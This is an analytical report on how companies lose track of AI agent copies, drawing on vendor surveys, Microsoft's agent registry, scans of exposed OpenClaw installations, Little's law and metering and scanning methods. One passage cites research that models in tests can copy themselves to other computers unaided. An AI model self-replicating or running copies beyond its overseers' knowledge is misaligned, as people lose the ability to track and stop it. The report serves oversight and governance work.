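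Koomey blames management more than technology. He told CIO's *1 in 3 data center servers is a zombie* that the number of comatose physical servers was "a massive indictment of how data centers are managed and operated". Computerworld noted that his 30% figure for 2014 matched a separate study from 2008. The clean-up at the four sites also supports his view. Buying and installing a server was presumably about as hard in 2015 as in 2014, yet the comatose share fell by three-quarters once managers had a list and a reason to act on it. But the study had no control group, and managers who agree to such monitoring may be more willing than most to clean up.

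The similar shares of comatose physical and virtual machines are the best evidence against easy copying as the main cause. Companies left about a quarter of their physical servers comatose, even though servers are slow and expensive to acquire. If easy copying were the main reason 30% of virtual machines were comatose, the physical share should have been far lower. Easy copying may account for the difference between the two, perhaps five to ten percentage points, while weak management can explain most of the rest.

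Easy copying increases the number of comatose machines much more than their share. Suppose a company replaces 200 physical servers, of which 25% are comatose, with 1,000 virtual machines, of which 30% are comatose. The number of comatose machines rises from 50 to 300. If the share had stayed at 25%, there would be 250, so the growth in machines accounts for 200 of the 250 additional comatose machines and the higher share for the other 50.

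## What is known about untracked agents in companies

Koomey and Taylor could report that about 30% of the virtual machines in their sample were comatose because software monitored every machine. By contrast, most of the evidence on AI agents comes from surveys in which managers describe what they know about their own company. Companies that sell tools for building or managing agents paid for nearly all of these surveys.

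### The 82% figure

The most direct evidence is an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. In the survey, 82% said they had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Yet 68% said they were highly confident in their view of the agents in their organisation. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who interpreted the answers.

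The wording of the 82% finding varies. According to the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% discovered at least one agent or workflow that the security or IT team had not known about. Simko (2026), in *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token Security, describes agents created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams.

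The headline is a stronger claim than the other two versions. An agent is no longer unknown once a company discovers it, so the survey shows how many companies had unknown agents at some point in the year, not how many have them now. An agent may also have been unknown only to the security team, if the department that built it had listed it and named an owner. And "workflow" could include automated scripts that many people would not call agents. Of the respondents, 51% had found unexpected agents in internal automation or scripting environments, and 47% had found them on language model platforms, a category that includes custom assistants and plugins.

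Of the respondents, 68% claimed high visibility and 82% had found an unknown agent, so at least half must have done both. The Alliance takes this as misplaced confidence. It may be in some cases, but a security team that has 1,000 agents on its list and finds one more had missed only 0.1% of them. Teams that search carefully also find more unknown agents, while a company that never looked would be among the 18% that reported none.

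Some of the unknown agents may be old ones that everybody forgot. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), only 19% of respondents were highly confident that they fully retire their agents.

### Why "at least one" does not give a share

The 82% is the share of companies with at least one unknown agent, but the argument from virtual machines depends on the share of agents that are unknown, which can be much smaller. Suppose that every company has *n* agents and that each agent independently has the same chance *p* of being unknown. The chance that a company has at least one unknown agent is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If that chance is 82%, *p* is about 16% for companies with 10 agents, 1.7% for those with 100, and 0.17% for those with 1,000.

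In practice, unknown agents probably come in clusters, because a team that doesn't register its first agent is unlikely to register its next ten. The same 82% would then imply a higher share of unknown agents than the model gives, and the share would be higher still if companies failed to find some of them. The survey is therefore consistent with companies having lost track of a small fraction of their agents or most of them.

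### Other surveys and their sponsors

Four other surveys cover similar topics. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) presents a survey that the Alliance ran a few months earlier for Zenity, another security vendor. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a survey in the United States and Britain. OutSystems, which sells a platform for building agents, published the results of its survey in *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* (2026). SAP LeanIX (2026), which sells software for tracking a company's IT systems, surveyed its own customers.

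| Survey | Who answered | Main result on tracking | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | 82% had found an unknown agent or workflow | Token Security |
| Cloud Security Alliance, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | 54% had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents | Zenity |
| Gravitee, December 2025 | 750 technology executives | 47% of agents were not actively monitored and secured | Gravitee |
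| OutSystems, December 2025 to January 2026 | about 1,900 IT leaders | 94% were concerned about sprawl | OutSystems |
| SAP LeanIX, March 2026 | 228 enterprise architects and IT decision-makers | 49% had at least partial visibility of agents | SAP LeanIX |

The survey for Zenity comes closest to measuring the share of unowned agents, because respondents estimated what proportion of their company's agents had a defined owner. Of the respondents, 15% put it between 76% and 100%, and 34% put it between 26% and 50%. If everybody else chose one of the two remaining bands, the average proportion without an owner could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. This average depends on the accuracy of the respondents' estimates, and it gives a company with five agents the same weight as one with 5,000. The finding that 54% had unsanctioned agents is even harder to interpret, since respondents could only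 report agents they already knew about.

Gravitee's 47% concerns monitoring, so it doesn't measure the share of agents missing from companies' lists. A company can list an agent and give it a named owner and a working stop button without anyone actively monitoring it. The number is also in some doubt, because CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) gives the average proportion of agents not monitored and secured as 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so someone may have confused the monitored share with the unmonitored one.

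Either figure could be far from the true share of all agents, because an average across companies doesn't account for how many agents each company has. Suppose one company has 10 agents and monitors none of them, while another has 1,000 and fails to monitor 60. The unmonitored shares are 100% and 6%, which average 53%, but only 70 of the 1,010 agents, or about 7%, are unmonitored.

Gravitee also estimates that large firms in the two countries have 3 million agents. According to CSO Online, Gravitee multiplied the respondents' average of 36.9 agents by the estimated number of businesses with at least 250 employees, about 85,000. A few respondents with very large numbers of agents could raise the average considerably, and therefore the total.

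The SAP LeanIX result depends on who answered the survey. Enterprise architects plan how a company's IT systems fit together, and they take part in managing agents at only 34% of the companies surveyed. The IT department may be able to see agents that the architect cannot. Only 44% of the companies had deployed agents, with another 40% experimenting, so some respondents may have had few agents to see. The more useful finding is that 48% of companies had not clearly defined who was responsible for managing agents, which makes unowned agents likely but doesn't show how many there are.

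In a survey by OutSystems, 94% of respondents were concerned about sprawl, but only 12% used a central platform to control it. *The State of AI Development in 2026* (Alexander, 2026), an article on the company's blog, calls this difference an "82-point gap". However, only 39% of respondents were very or extremely concerned. The 55% who were less concerned may have felt that their existing controls were good enough.

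The sponsors' interests may have influenced the choice of survey questions and which results the publishers put in the headlines, though they do not make the answers false. The Cloud Security Alliance had the same arrangement for a third survey in January 2026, described in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*. Aembit paid for that survey and helped write the questions, and its chief executive used the results to argue for access controls on agents.

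Practitioners describe a similar problem in interviews, but without numbers. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on a survey of 370 executives and interviews with ten practitioners and experts in AI governance, the work of setting and enforcing a company's rules for AI. The practitioners worried about thousands of agents created without clear accountability, and nearly all of them wanted an inventory of agents before anything else. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

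None of these surveys reports how many copies were running. A respondent who reports 37 agents is probably counting designs or deployments, which a manager can look up or remember. Only the logs of the platforms the agents run on would show the number of copies.

### Gartner's forecast and Microsoft's inventory

The technology research firm Gartner (2026) predicts that the average company in the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest by revenue, will have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The announcement does not explain how Gartner made the forecast or what it counts as an agent. Gartner also reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for agents, which again measures opinion.

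Microsoft's count of its own agents casts doubt on Gartner's 2025 figure. When Microsoft announced Agent 365, its product for tracking agents, in late 2025, it said it had more than 100,000 agents in its internal systems. Microsoft is in the Fortune Global 500, so its agents alone would bring the average across the 500 companies to at least 200. Gartner must have used a narrower definition of an agent for 2025, or meant a typical company rather than the arithmetic average. If the 2028 figure uses a broader definition, part of the predicted growth comes from the change in definition.

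Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reports that the company could see more than 500,000 agents internally by March 2026. This is over three times Gartner's forecast for 2028, but Microsoft is hardly typical, because it sells agent software and encourages its employees to build agents.

The 500,000 are entries in a registry. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* explains that Agent 365 records each agent's owner, the platform it was built on, its intended users and its lifecycle stage. The entries include simple assistants that employees made for themselves, and some are unused or duplicates. They correspond to designs or deployments, most of which are idle at any given moment.

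Microsoft's usage figures suggest that most of its agents are idle most of the time. Over 28 days, they produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees, or about one response per agent every eight days. At most about 13% of the agents responded on an average day. If each response took one minute, an average of about 45 copies would have been running at a time. At ten minutes each, the average would have been about 450. These estimates leave out agents that work in the background without responding to an employee, but they suggest that registered agents could outnumber running copies by a factor of a thousand or more.

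A registry can also undercount agents. Microsoft later introduced an agent called Cowork, which had 58,000 active users when administrators analysed it. A registry could list Cowork as one agent while thousands of employees were each running a copy.

The inventory also does not show how many agents Microsoft has missed. The registry helps administrators find agents without owners, and staff work with the teams that run the platforms to investigate discrepancies, but Microsoft has not published how many ownerless agents or discrepancies it has found. Microsoft (2026) did not announce until May that Agent 365 could import lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the feature was then still in preview. The March count may therefore have left out agents that Microsoft's employees were running there.

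Inventories at other companies suggest that the surveys undercount agents. Microsoft reported tens of millions of agents in its customers' registries after two months, and tens of thousands of customers adopting the product. If those are the same customers, they average between 100 and 10,000 agents each, compared with 37 in Gravitee's survey. The difference may be because early customers are unusually large or keen on agents, or because managers answering surveys think of the agents their departments launched and forget the assistants that individual employees made.

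### Counting exposed agents from outside

Some measurements do not depend on what managers know. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own computer or a rented server and connect to their mailbox, calendar and other services. It normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but many users opened it to the internet so they could reach it from anywhere. Security companies could then find these copies by scanning.

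Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that early scans found an increase from about 1,000 exposed installations to 21,639 in less than a week at the end of January 2026. Censys, which maps devices on the internet, searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Another security company, Bitsight, sent a test message every day to the port, or numbered network entrance, that OpenClaw uses by default. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that Bitsight found more than 30,000 distinct installations between 27 January and 8 February. This total includes installations that had disappeared before the last scan.

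Later counts vary even more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations at 28,663 network addresses, so counting addresses instead would have given a total 29% lower. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) compares SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 with the 63,070 in Censys's data on 31 March, and attributes the 53% fall largely to users securing their installations. But some of the fall may be due to the change of method, because the two numbers come from different companies' scans. CyberDesserts warns that counts from two scanning methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

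A scan can miss a running agent. Closing the port removes the installation from the count, but the agent keeps its permissions and can continue working. Censys notes that many users reportedly reach OpenClaw through a protected tunnel, though how many is unknown. The count of exposed installations is therefore a minimum for the total number installed.

The owner of an exposed agent may still know about it, as a hobbyist who rents a server for $5 a month to try OpenClaw would. Bitsight matched addresses to organisations and found installations in healthcare, finance, insurance and government, but the largest group was in the technology sector, which includes the hosting companies that rent out such servers. Somebody would have to compare the scan with a hospital's records to find out whether the hospital had lost track of an installation. One installation may also run several copies of an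 agent at once, or none.

Public sites for agents can make the number of running agents look too high. Moltbook, a discussion site where agents post and reply to one another, opened on 27 January and, according to Censys, quickly attracted thousands of bots. Censys could not tell how much of the activity was genuine. An account is weak evidence of a separate running agent, because one program could open several accounts and an account can remain after its agent has stopped.

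Monitoring software inside companies' cloud accounts could give a better answer, since it can detect agents whether or not anyone has listed them. The Cloud Security Alliance has published data of this kind showing that 56% of the organisations using AI had agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) in production. The software also detected hundreds of agents on Bedrock, an AWS service for running AI models. The published results do not compare these agents with the companies' own lists, so they do not show what share is untracked.

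### No published share of running copies

Agents unknown to the security or IT team are common, and many companies have not decided who is responsible for their agents. No published study gives the share of running copies that are unlisted, unowned or unreachable. The evidence is roughly comparable to what existed for virtual machines in 2009, when vendors had estimates and anecdotes but nobody had monitored thousands of machines across several companies.

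Even knowing reliably what share of agent designs is untracked would not show how many running copies are untracked. Microsoft's registry could miss thousands of running copies if it omitted only Cowork, but it would miss none if it omitted 50,000 unused designs.

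## How cheaply agents are copied, and what limits the number running

No published figure gives the share of copies that are untracked, so the best available estimate starts from how often copies are created and how long they last. The argument from virtual machines correctly assumes that agents are easier to start than virtual machines. But an agent uses a lot of computation while it works, and the provider usually measures that computation, which may make agents easier to count.

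### Starting a copy without approval

A person normally clones a virtual machine, or a script does so under a rule that a person wrote, such as adding a web server whenever traffic doubles. Software can start agents under similar rules, and on Anthropic's service a single API request can start one. Somebody has to approve the software that sends the requests and give it an access key. After that, it can start 3,000 copies an hour without anyone checking each one.

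Agents can also start other agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude hands a task to a sub-agent when the task matches the sub-agent's description, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic also says that Claude can start a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation so far if the user has turned on fork mode. According to a reply in *Subagents don't maximize parallel dispatch*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, the model decides how many sub-agents to run at once, though adding "up to 4 in parallel" to the instructions changes the result. Arbel and colleagues cite the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as saying that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task.

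*The Ann Arbor Architecture for Agent-Oriented Programming* (Dong, 2025) describes Postline, a prototype whose agents communicate by email. When a user or an agent writes to an address that does not exist, the system creates an agent there, with no separate creation step. A sender can also request a clone through the address, so a message to "ibn.sina" produces a copy of the agent "sina", if there is one. A misspelt address would presumably create an agent too, and the sender might mistake its reply for one from the intended agent.

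Dong left out the creation step to make it easier to write procedures in which agents clone themselves. An attempt to have agents clone themselves in series had only limited success, and Dong concluded that this freedom needs stricter control of behaviour and resources, or the agents could accidentally overwhelm the system. That would not take long, because if one agent starts ten and each new agent starts ten more, there are 1,111 agents after three rounds.

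Some products require the user's permission before an agent can start copies. Claude Code's agent teams, in which several sessions work together, stay off until the user changes a setting, according to Anthropic. The user then approves the ability to start copies, not each copy. An employee with permission to create virtual machines is in much the same position, but the agent can use the permission itself, which is new, and can do so at any hour and as often as the task seems to require.

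People who run several agents in parallel can lose track of the work even when they started everything themselves. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, could not remember where a feature finished the day before was, or even whether it was on a cloud machine. A crash had wiped the temporary folder that held it, but Claude Code could rebuild the feature from session logs that nobody had asked for. Willison had lost code rather than a running agent.

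All these agents start copies through a service provided for the purpose. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that, in tests, models can now also copy themselves to other computers without human help. It is much less clear whether they would do so unprompted or succeed in ordinary conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence from models released up to mid-2025 as speculative.

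### From starts per hour to copies running

A formula from the study of queues, known as Little's law, connects the number of copies started with the number running:

L = λW

Here L is the average number of copies running, λ (lambda) is the average number of starts per hour, and W is the average life of a copy in hours. If a company starts 3,000 copies an hour and each lasts six minutes (0.1 hours), then 3,000 × 0.1 = 300 copies are running on average.

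Little (1961) proved the relation in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*. Others had sometimes argued for it informally before. Little (2011) gives a much shorter proof for a limited period in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, which one day's figures illustrate. In 24 hours the company starts 72,000 copies, which run for a total of 7,200 hours. The average number running is therefore 7,200/24 = 300, and the average life is 7,200/72,000 = 0.1 hours. In general, if N copies start in T hours and run for a total of A copy-hours, then L = A/T, λ = N/T and W = A/N, so λW = (N/T) × (A/N) = A/T = L.

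The result is exact for any period that begins and ends with nothing running, even if most copies start at lunchtime. If some copies are already running when the period begins, Little counts them among the arrivals. But L is an average, and the number running at the busiest moment may be several times higher. Little also points out that the formula describes what has already happened. Using it to forecast requires assuming that starts and lifetimes will stay about the same.

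Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the company's logs show 3,000 starts an hour and its servers hold an average of 500 copies, the average copy must last ten minutes. If its engineers believe that a copy lasts six minutes, either ordinary tasks take longer than they think or a few copies are lasting far longer than the rest.

### Copies that fail to end

Suppose that 1% of the copies never end on their own, perhaps because they are waiting for a reply that will not come or because the agent that started them is gone. Somebody finds and stops each one after 30 days, or 720 hours. Little (2011) shows that the formula applies to each class of items separately and that the results can be added. The 2,970 ordinary copies started each hour contribute 2,970 × 0.1 = 297 running copies, and the 30 that do not end on their own contribute 30 × 720 = 21,600.

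There are 720 forgotten copies after one day and 5,040 after a week. The number levels off at 21,600 on the thirtieth day, because people are then finding old ones as fast as new ones appear. By that time, about 99% of the running copies are forgotten ones, even though 99% of new copies end normally.

| Starts per hour | Share that fail to end | Time until somebody stops them | Forgotten copies running | Share of all running copies |
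|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 30 days | 21,600 | 99% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 30 days | 43,200 | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 days | 2,160 | 88% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 8 hours | 240 | 45% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 1 hour | 30 | 9% |

Doubling the number of starts doubles the number of forgotten copies but does not change their share of running copies. If *f* is the fraction that fail to end, *D* the time until somebody stops them and *W* the life of an ordinary copy, the forgotten share is *fD* / (*fD* + (1 − *f*)*W*). Because this expression does not include the number of starts, cheap copying can raise the share only indirectly, for example if people take less care to end copies that cost nothing to start. Stopping forgotten copies after eight hours, the maximum session length on AWS's newer platform, reduces their number by almost 99%.

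Applying the same expression to virtual machines shows how they differ from agents. Suppose a company creates five virtual machines a week, uses nine-tenths of them for a year each, and leaves the rest running, forgotten, for three years. It will eventually have 234 machines in use and 78 forgotten ones, a forgotten share of 25%. A forgotten machine lasts three times as long as an ordinary one. In the example with agents, a forgotten copy lasts 7,200 times as long, so even a tiny failure rate has a large effect. To keep the forgotten share down to 25%, no more than about one agent copy in 22,000 could fail to end.

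The 1% failure rate and the 30 days to discovery are assumptions, and no published data give the real rate or the usual time. The platform may also list all 21,600 copies that failed to end, with owners who can stop them, in which case none would be unaccounted for.

### Idle copies and working copies

A virtual machine costs money mainly because it occupies many gigabytes of disk and, while it runs, a share of its host's memory. An idle agent can take up far less. In one of Dong's experiments, a long conversation with an agent came to about 17,700 tokens, or roughly 70 kilobytes of text. A 20-gigabyte virtual machine image is more than 200,000 times as large. Dong expects agents' connections to stay open for long periods with little activity, and designed Postline so that one computer could run thousands of the processes that serve those connections. An agent with its own sandbox costs more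 to keep, unless the platform suspends the sandbox.

An agent uses more computation when it does something. To produce each new message, the model generally has to process the conversation so far, so the 17,700 tokens count again every time. At about 113 messages an hour, this agent would use 2 million tokens an hour. A clone inherits the history and has to process it too. Shortening the history is not always possible. Dong tried starting new agents from a written summary of everything an experienced agent had learned, but they could not reliably produce messages in the right format.

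The expense makes it unlikely that 21,600 busy copies would go unnoticed for a month. If each working copy uses 2 million tokens an hour and the provider charges an average of $1 per million, the company's 297 ordinary copies cost about $14,300 a day. The copies that fail to end would add about $17,300 on the first day if they all kept working, more than doubling that day's bill.

The bill is good at revealing forgotten copies that are busy, but mostly idle copies could escape notice for much longer. If each of the 21,600 copies made a single request of 20,000 tokens a day, together they would cost $432 a day, or about 3% of the ordinary bill. Few finance departments would investigate a difference of that size, yet one request a day may be enough for an agent to send a customer the wrong price or renew a subscription.

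### Hardware as a ceiling

Arbel and colleagues argue that agents depend on money, energy and above all computation, a claim they call the "resource constraint thesis". They use it to argue that the law could influence an agent by controlling its resources, since an agent cannot run without computing power. Computing power also limits how many copies can run at once. A company can create as many agent designs and saved conversations as its disks will hold, but each running copy needs capacity on the available chips.

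The maximum number of copies that private hardware can run is fairly easy to estimate. Each eight-chip machine in LMSYS's test generated about 80 million tokens an hour. If a copy uses 2 million tokens for each hour it works, one machine could support 40 copies working continuously. The true number would probably be higher, because most of an agent's tokens are history, which a machine can process faster than it can write new text. If each copy worked only a tenth of the time, the machine could support 400. A smaller model would raise the number further. An auditor who knows what hardware a company owns can therefore estimate a rough maximum without a list of agents, but cannot tell from it how many of the copies running are untracked.

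When a provider hosts the model, its chips serve many customers, and a single customer is unlikely to fill them. A customer usually first reaches the provider's rate limit, the maximum number of requests or tokens it accepts from one account in a given time. For example, a limit of 10 million tokens a minute would allow 300 copies to work at 2 million tokens an hour each. In the example above, 300 forgotten copies would have accumulated after ten hours. If they kept working, they would use about half the allowance, and customers would have to wait for replies. Ordinary tasks would also take longer than six minutes, so by Little's law more copies would be running at once, which would slow everything down further.

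### Who holds the meter

The provider of a hosted model charges by the token, so it counts the tokens in every request and reports the count to the customer. Postline attaches this count to each message, and in Dong's experiment it fell from 17,727 to 16,919 tokens after the agent deleted part of its memory. The provider has these records whether or not anybody has registered the agent, and billing gives it a reason to keep them accurate. Virtual machines on a company's own hosts created no such records with an outside supplier.

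They record tokens, however, so the number of copies has to be calculated. Suppose the retail group's bill for a 30-day month covers 12 billion tokens, and the logs of its registered agents account for all but 800 million. At 2 million tokens per copy-hour, the remainder is 400 untracked copy-hours. This could be one copy that ran for almost 17 days or 4,000 copies that ran for six minutes each. Either way, an average of 400/720, or about 0.56, untracked copies were running at any moment during the month.

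The estimate depends on how many tokens each copy used per hour. If each untracked copy used 500,000 tokens an hour, there were 1,600 copy-hours, and if each used 8 million, there were 100. An error of 2% in the logs of the registered agents would change the result by 112 copy-hours. Employees testing prompts without an agent may also have used some of the tokens. The group can use the bill to learn that something is missing from its records, and roughly how much, but it would have to compare the bill with other records to find the copies and their owners.

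When a company runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no outside party measures its usage. The company can measure usage itself and may learn more than it would from a provider's bill, since it controls the whole system. But nobody else depends on those measurements, and an employee with a powerful desktop computer can run an agent without generating a bill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes a related point about misuse: once people can download a model, its developer no longer hosts it, and users can switch off any monitoring that came with it.

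Some use of open-weight models can be measured, because many people use them through a hosting service. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2025 open models accounted for about a third of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. OpenRouter counted those tokens, so that third was metered use. Its data would not include use on private machines, and the amount of that use is unknown. Whether use can be counted depends less on whether a model's files are public than on whether somebody outside the company using the model runs it and bills for it.

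### IBM's meter for virtual machines

Software companies faced a similar problem when their customers adopted virtual machines. IBM charges for many of its products by the number of processor cores that can run them. A customer running a database in one small virtual machine did not want to pay for every core in the server, but IBM could not see how large the virtual machine was or whether the customer had cloned it.

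IBM offered customers a lower price in return for a count of the cores available to each product. Under the rules in IBM's *Virtualization Capacity (Sub-capacity) Licensing*, a customer pays for those cores or for the physical capacity of the server, whichever is lower. Suppose a 32-core server has two virtual machines with four cores each, and both run the product. The customer needs licences for eight cores, and cloning one of the machines raises this to 12. Once eight such machines have used up the 32 cores, further clones require no more licences, because the total is capped at the server's physical capacity.

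To get this price, a new customer has to install IBM's metering tool within 90 days of first using the product in this way. Otherwise, the customer pays for all 32 cores, which is four times as much for the two original machines.

The tool monitors the machines continuously and records the largest number of cores available to each product. IBM's *Sub-Capacity FAQs Terms and Conditions* rules out averaging the peaks or allowing a grace period, so even an extra clone that runs for one afternoon needs a licence. The customer is supposed to buy the licence before making the clone, but the tool only reports usage afterwards. Somebody has to compare the reports with the licences at least once a quarter, or every week if the machines change often. IBM likens this to preparing financial accounts and keeps the right to audit the result. It recommends leaving the tool on even where a server's configuration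 is supposedly permanent, since somebody may change it without the asset manager knowing.

Some smaller companies could once keep the count by hand, but IBM stopped accepting new exceptions of this kind in May 2023. IBM has also extended metering to containers, for which it requires a separate tool, so the method has already been adapted to one change in technology.

IBM does not compare the number of forgotten machines at customers with and without its licence-counting tool, so the tool's effect on sprawl is unknown. The count covers only machines that run IBM's products, so it can leave out a forgotten test server with free software. An idle machine also needs as many licences as a busy one, and the reports do not show whether anybody still wants it. Still, IBM's example shows that a supplier can get its customers to keep a continuous count of something they can copy in minutes, if it charges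 them enough for failing to.

IBM had to ask customers to install a meter because its software ran on their machines. Providers of hosted models already run the meter themselves, so IBM's method transfers most easily to those models. It is harder to apply to open-weight models on private hardware, because a developer that gives its model away has no licence fees to protect and little reason to demand a count.

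### Quotas, entitlements and internal charges

A quota can prevent use that a meter would only record afterwards. mcp.directory's *Running Claude Code agents in parallel* gives the limits for one type of automated workflow in Claude Code as 16 agents at a time and 1,000 in total per run, with fewer at a time on computers with few processor cores. Like a spending ceiling on each copy, these per-run limits do not cap a company's total. If 50 developers each had two runs going, 1,600 agents could be working at once. Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide ceilings on the number of sub-agents running together, the rate of requests and the resources they consume. Such ceilings would also limit the damage if sub-agents kept running after somebody had stopped their parent.

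A company could also borrow the idea of an entitlement and require a permit for every running copy. The platform would issue the permit when a copy starts and take it back when the copy ends. With 400 permits and an average of 297 ordinary copies running, an average of 103 permits would be free. If 30 copies an hour failed to end, they would use up the free permits in about three and a half hours, and new tasks would have to wait. Someone would then have to investigate on the first day instead of the thirtieth. But an ordinary rush of customers could also exhaust the permits, and a manager under pressure might double the limit. The method would also miss copies that run without a permit from the platform, such as an agent on an employee's laptop.

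Kim and colleagues found that in private clouds, the people who could delete an unused machine often never saw its cost. Charging each department for its own use would deal with this problem, and should work well for busy copies. A copy that runs around the clock at $2 an hour costs $1,440 a month, enough for most managers to ask what it is for. But a copy that makes one 20,000-token request a day costs about 60 cents a month, and no one will spend ten minutes tracking it down to save that. A flat charge of $1 a day for every live copy, busy or idle, would give the department a better reason to end it. It would also discourage the department from registering the copy, so the platform would have to count copies itself.

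## Finding copies that nobody registered

When people have reasons not to register their agents, somebody has to search for the unregistered ones. Companies usually find unlisted equipment by scanning their networks at intervals, which works well for machines that stay where they are. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that large numbers of virtual machines would instead appear on a network briefly and then vanish, a problem they called transience.

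Their example was a computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. On an ordinary network, a worm soon infects every vulnerable machine, and administrators can then see which ones have it, clean them and patch them. But if people keep starting and suspending virtual machines, an infected one can appear, infect others and disappear before anyone detects it or finds out who owns it. Other machines come back from storage without the latest patches, so the infection persists at a low level and occasionally flares up.

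### How likely a scan is to find a copy

Suppose a company scans for running copies every T hours, and a copy that starts at a random time runs for W hours. The scan finds the copy only if the copy started during the W hours before the scan. Those hours make up W/T of the whole interval, so the chance of finding the copy is:

P = W/T if W is less than T, and 1 otherwise

A weekly scan has a 0.06% chance (6 minutes out of 10,080) of finding a copy that runs for six minutes. A virtual machine that runs for 200 days appears in at least 28 weekly scans. The company that starts 3,000 six-minute copies an hour starts 504,000 a week, and a weekly scan finds only the 300 or so running at the time.

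In October 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for US civilian federal agencies, issued *BOD 23-01*. The directive gave agencies until April 2023 to start searching their networks automatically every seven days. They also had to be able to begin an extra search within 72 hours of a request from CISA. A copy that runs for six minutes would be gone long before that deadline.

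The directive covers virtual machines, servers, laptops and printers, but CISA excludes "ephemeral assets, such as containers" and online software that another company manages. The weekly search would therefore not cover an agent in a container or, most likely, one on a model provider's agent service. Including containers would achieve little, because a weekly list would omit almost all the containers that had run.

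### Published lifetimes

Most virtual machines in today's public clouds have lifespans much closer to an agent's than to the 200-day machine's. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 88% of virtual machines in Google's cloud last less than an hour. A weekly scan has less than a 0.6% chance of finding any given one of these. *DVLA* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of requests in Alibaba's cloud are for machines that last less than a day.

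In Alibaba's cloud, virtual machines that last more than a month make up 2.5% of requests but use 93% of the core-hours (processor cores multiplied by the hours they are in use). A weekly scan finds all of them, so a company could account for nearly all the computing it pays for and still have no record of most of the machines it started.

Containers last an even shorter time. According to Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report*, which uses the security company's own data, 60% of them last a minute or less.

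There are few measurements for agents. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) used a public customer-service benchmark with simulated customers and ran most of the agents on AWS's agent service. The average conversation lasted 33 seconds. Unless the AWS customer's software closes the session, AWS keeps the small virtual machine reserved for another 15 minutes, so the machine lasts about 28 times as long as the conversation. An administrator who counted the machines would then find about 28 for every conversation in progress, 27 of them paused copies.

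| What the scan is looking for | How long it lasts | Chance that a weekly scan finds it | Chance that a daily scan finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service conversation (Sreenivasa) | 33 seconds on average | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| Most containers (Sysdig) | 1 minute or less | 0.01% or less | 0.07% or less |
| Agent copy in the worked example | 6 minutes | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Virtual machine of an unclosed session (Sreenivasa) | 15 minutes 33 seconds | 0.15% | 1.1% |
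| Most virtual machines in Google's cloud (Ling and colleagues) | under 1 hour | under 0.6% | under 4.2% |
| Forgotten agent copy in the worked example | 30 days | 100% | 100% |
| Long-running virtual machine | 200 days | 100% | 100% |

The formula assumes that copies start at random times. A scan that runs on Sunday nights will never find an agent that runs for six minutes at nine every weekday morning.

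A scan is much better at finding designs than at finding individual copies. If the complaints agent has hundreds of copies running at any time, the first scan will find some of them, and the company will learn that the design exists but won't know which copy paid a particular refund.

Scans also find forgotten copies, because these keep running for a long time. In the earlier example, 30 copies an hour failed to end and each ran for 30 days, so 21,600 accumulated. A weekly scan would find each one after three and a half days on average. If somebody stopped each copy as soon as it was found, the number running would fall to about 2,520.

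The age of copies helps show which to check first. Ling and colleagues give the example of a virtual machine with an expected life of 0.2 days when it starts. If it is still running after a day, it is expected to last another four days, and if it is still running after a week, another ten days. If agents behave similarly, a copy that appears in two consecutive weekly scans is likely to keep running for a while, so it is worth calling its owner.

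### Copies that are waiting

A scan that relies on signs of activity can also miss a running copy while it is waiting. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines one day's records of 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in everyday use. The median session was executing for only 20% of its life and spent the rest waiting for a person's approval, another agent's result or a new instruction. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted overnight.

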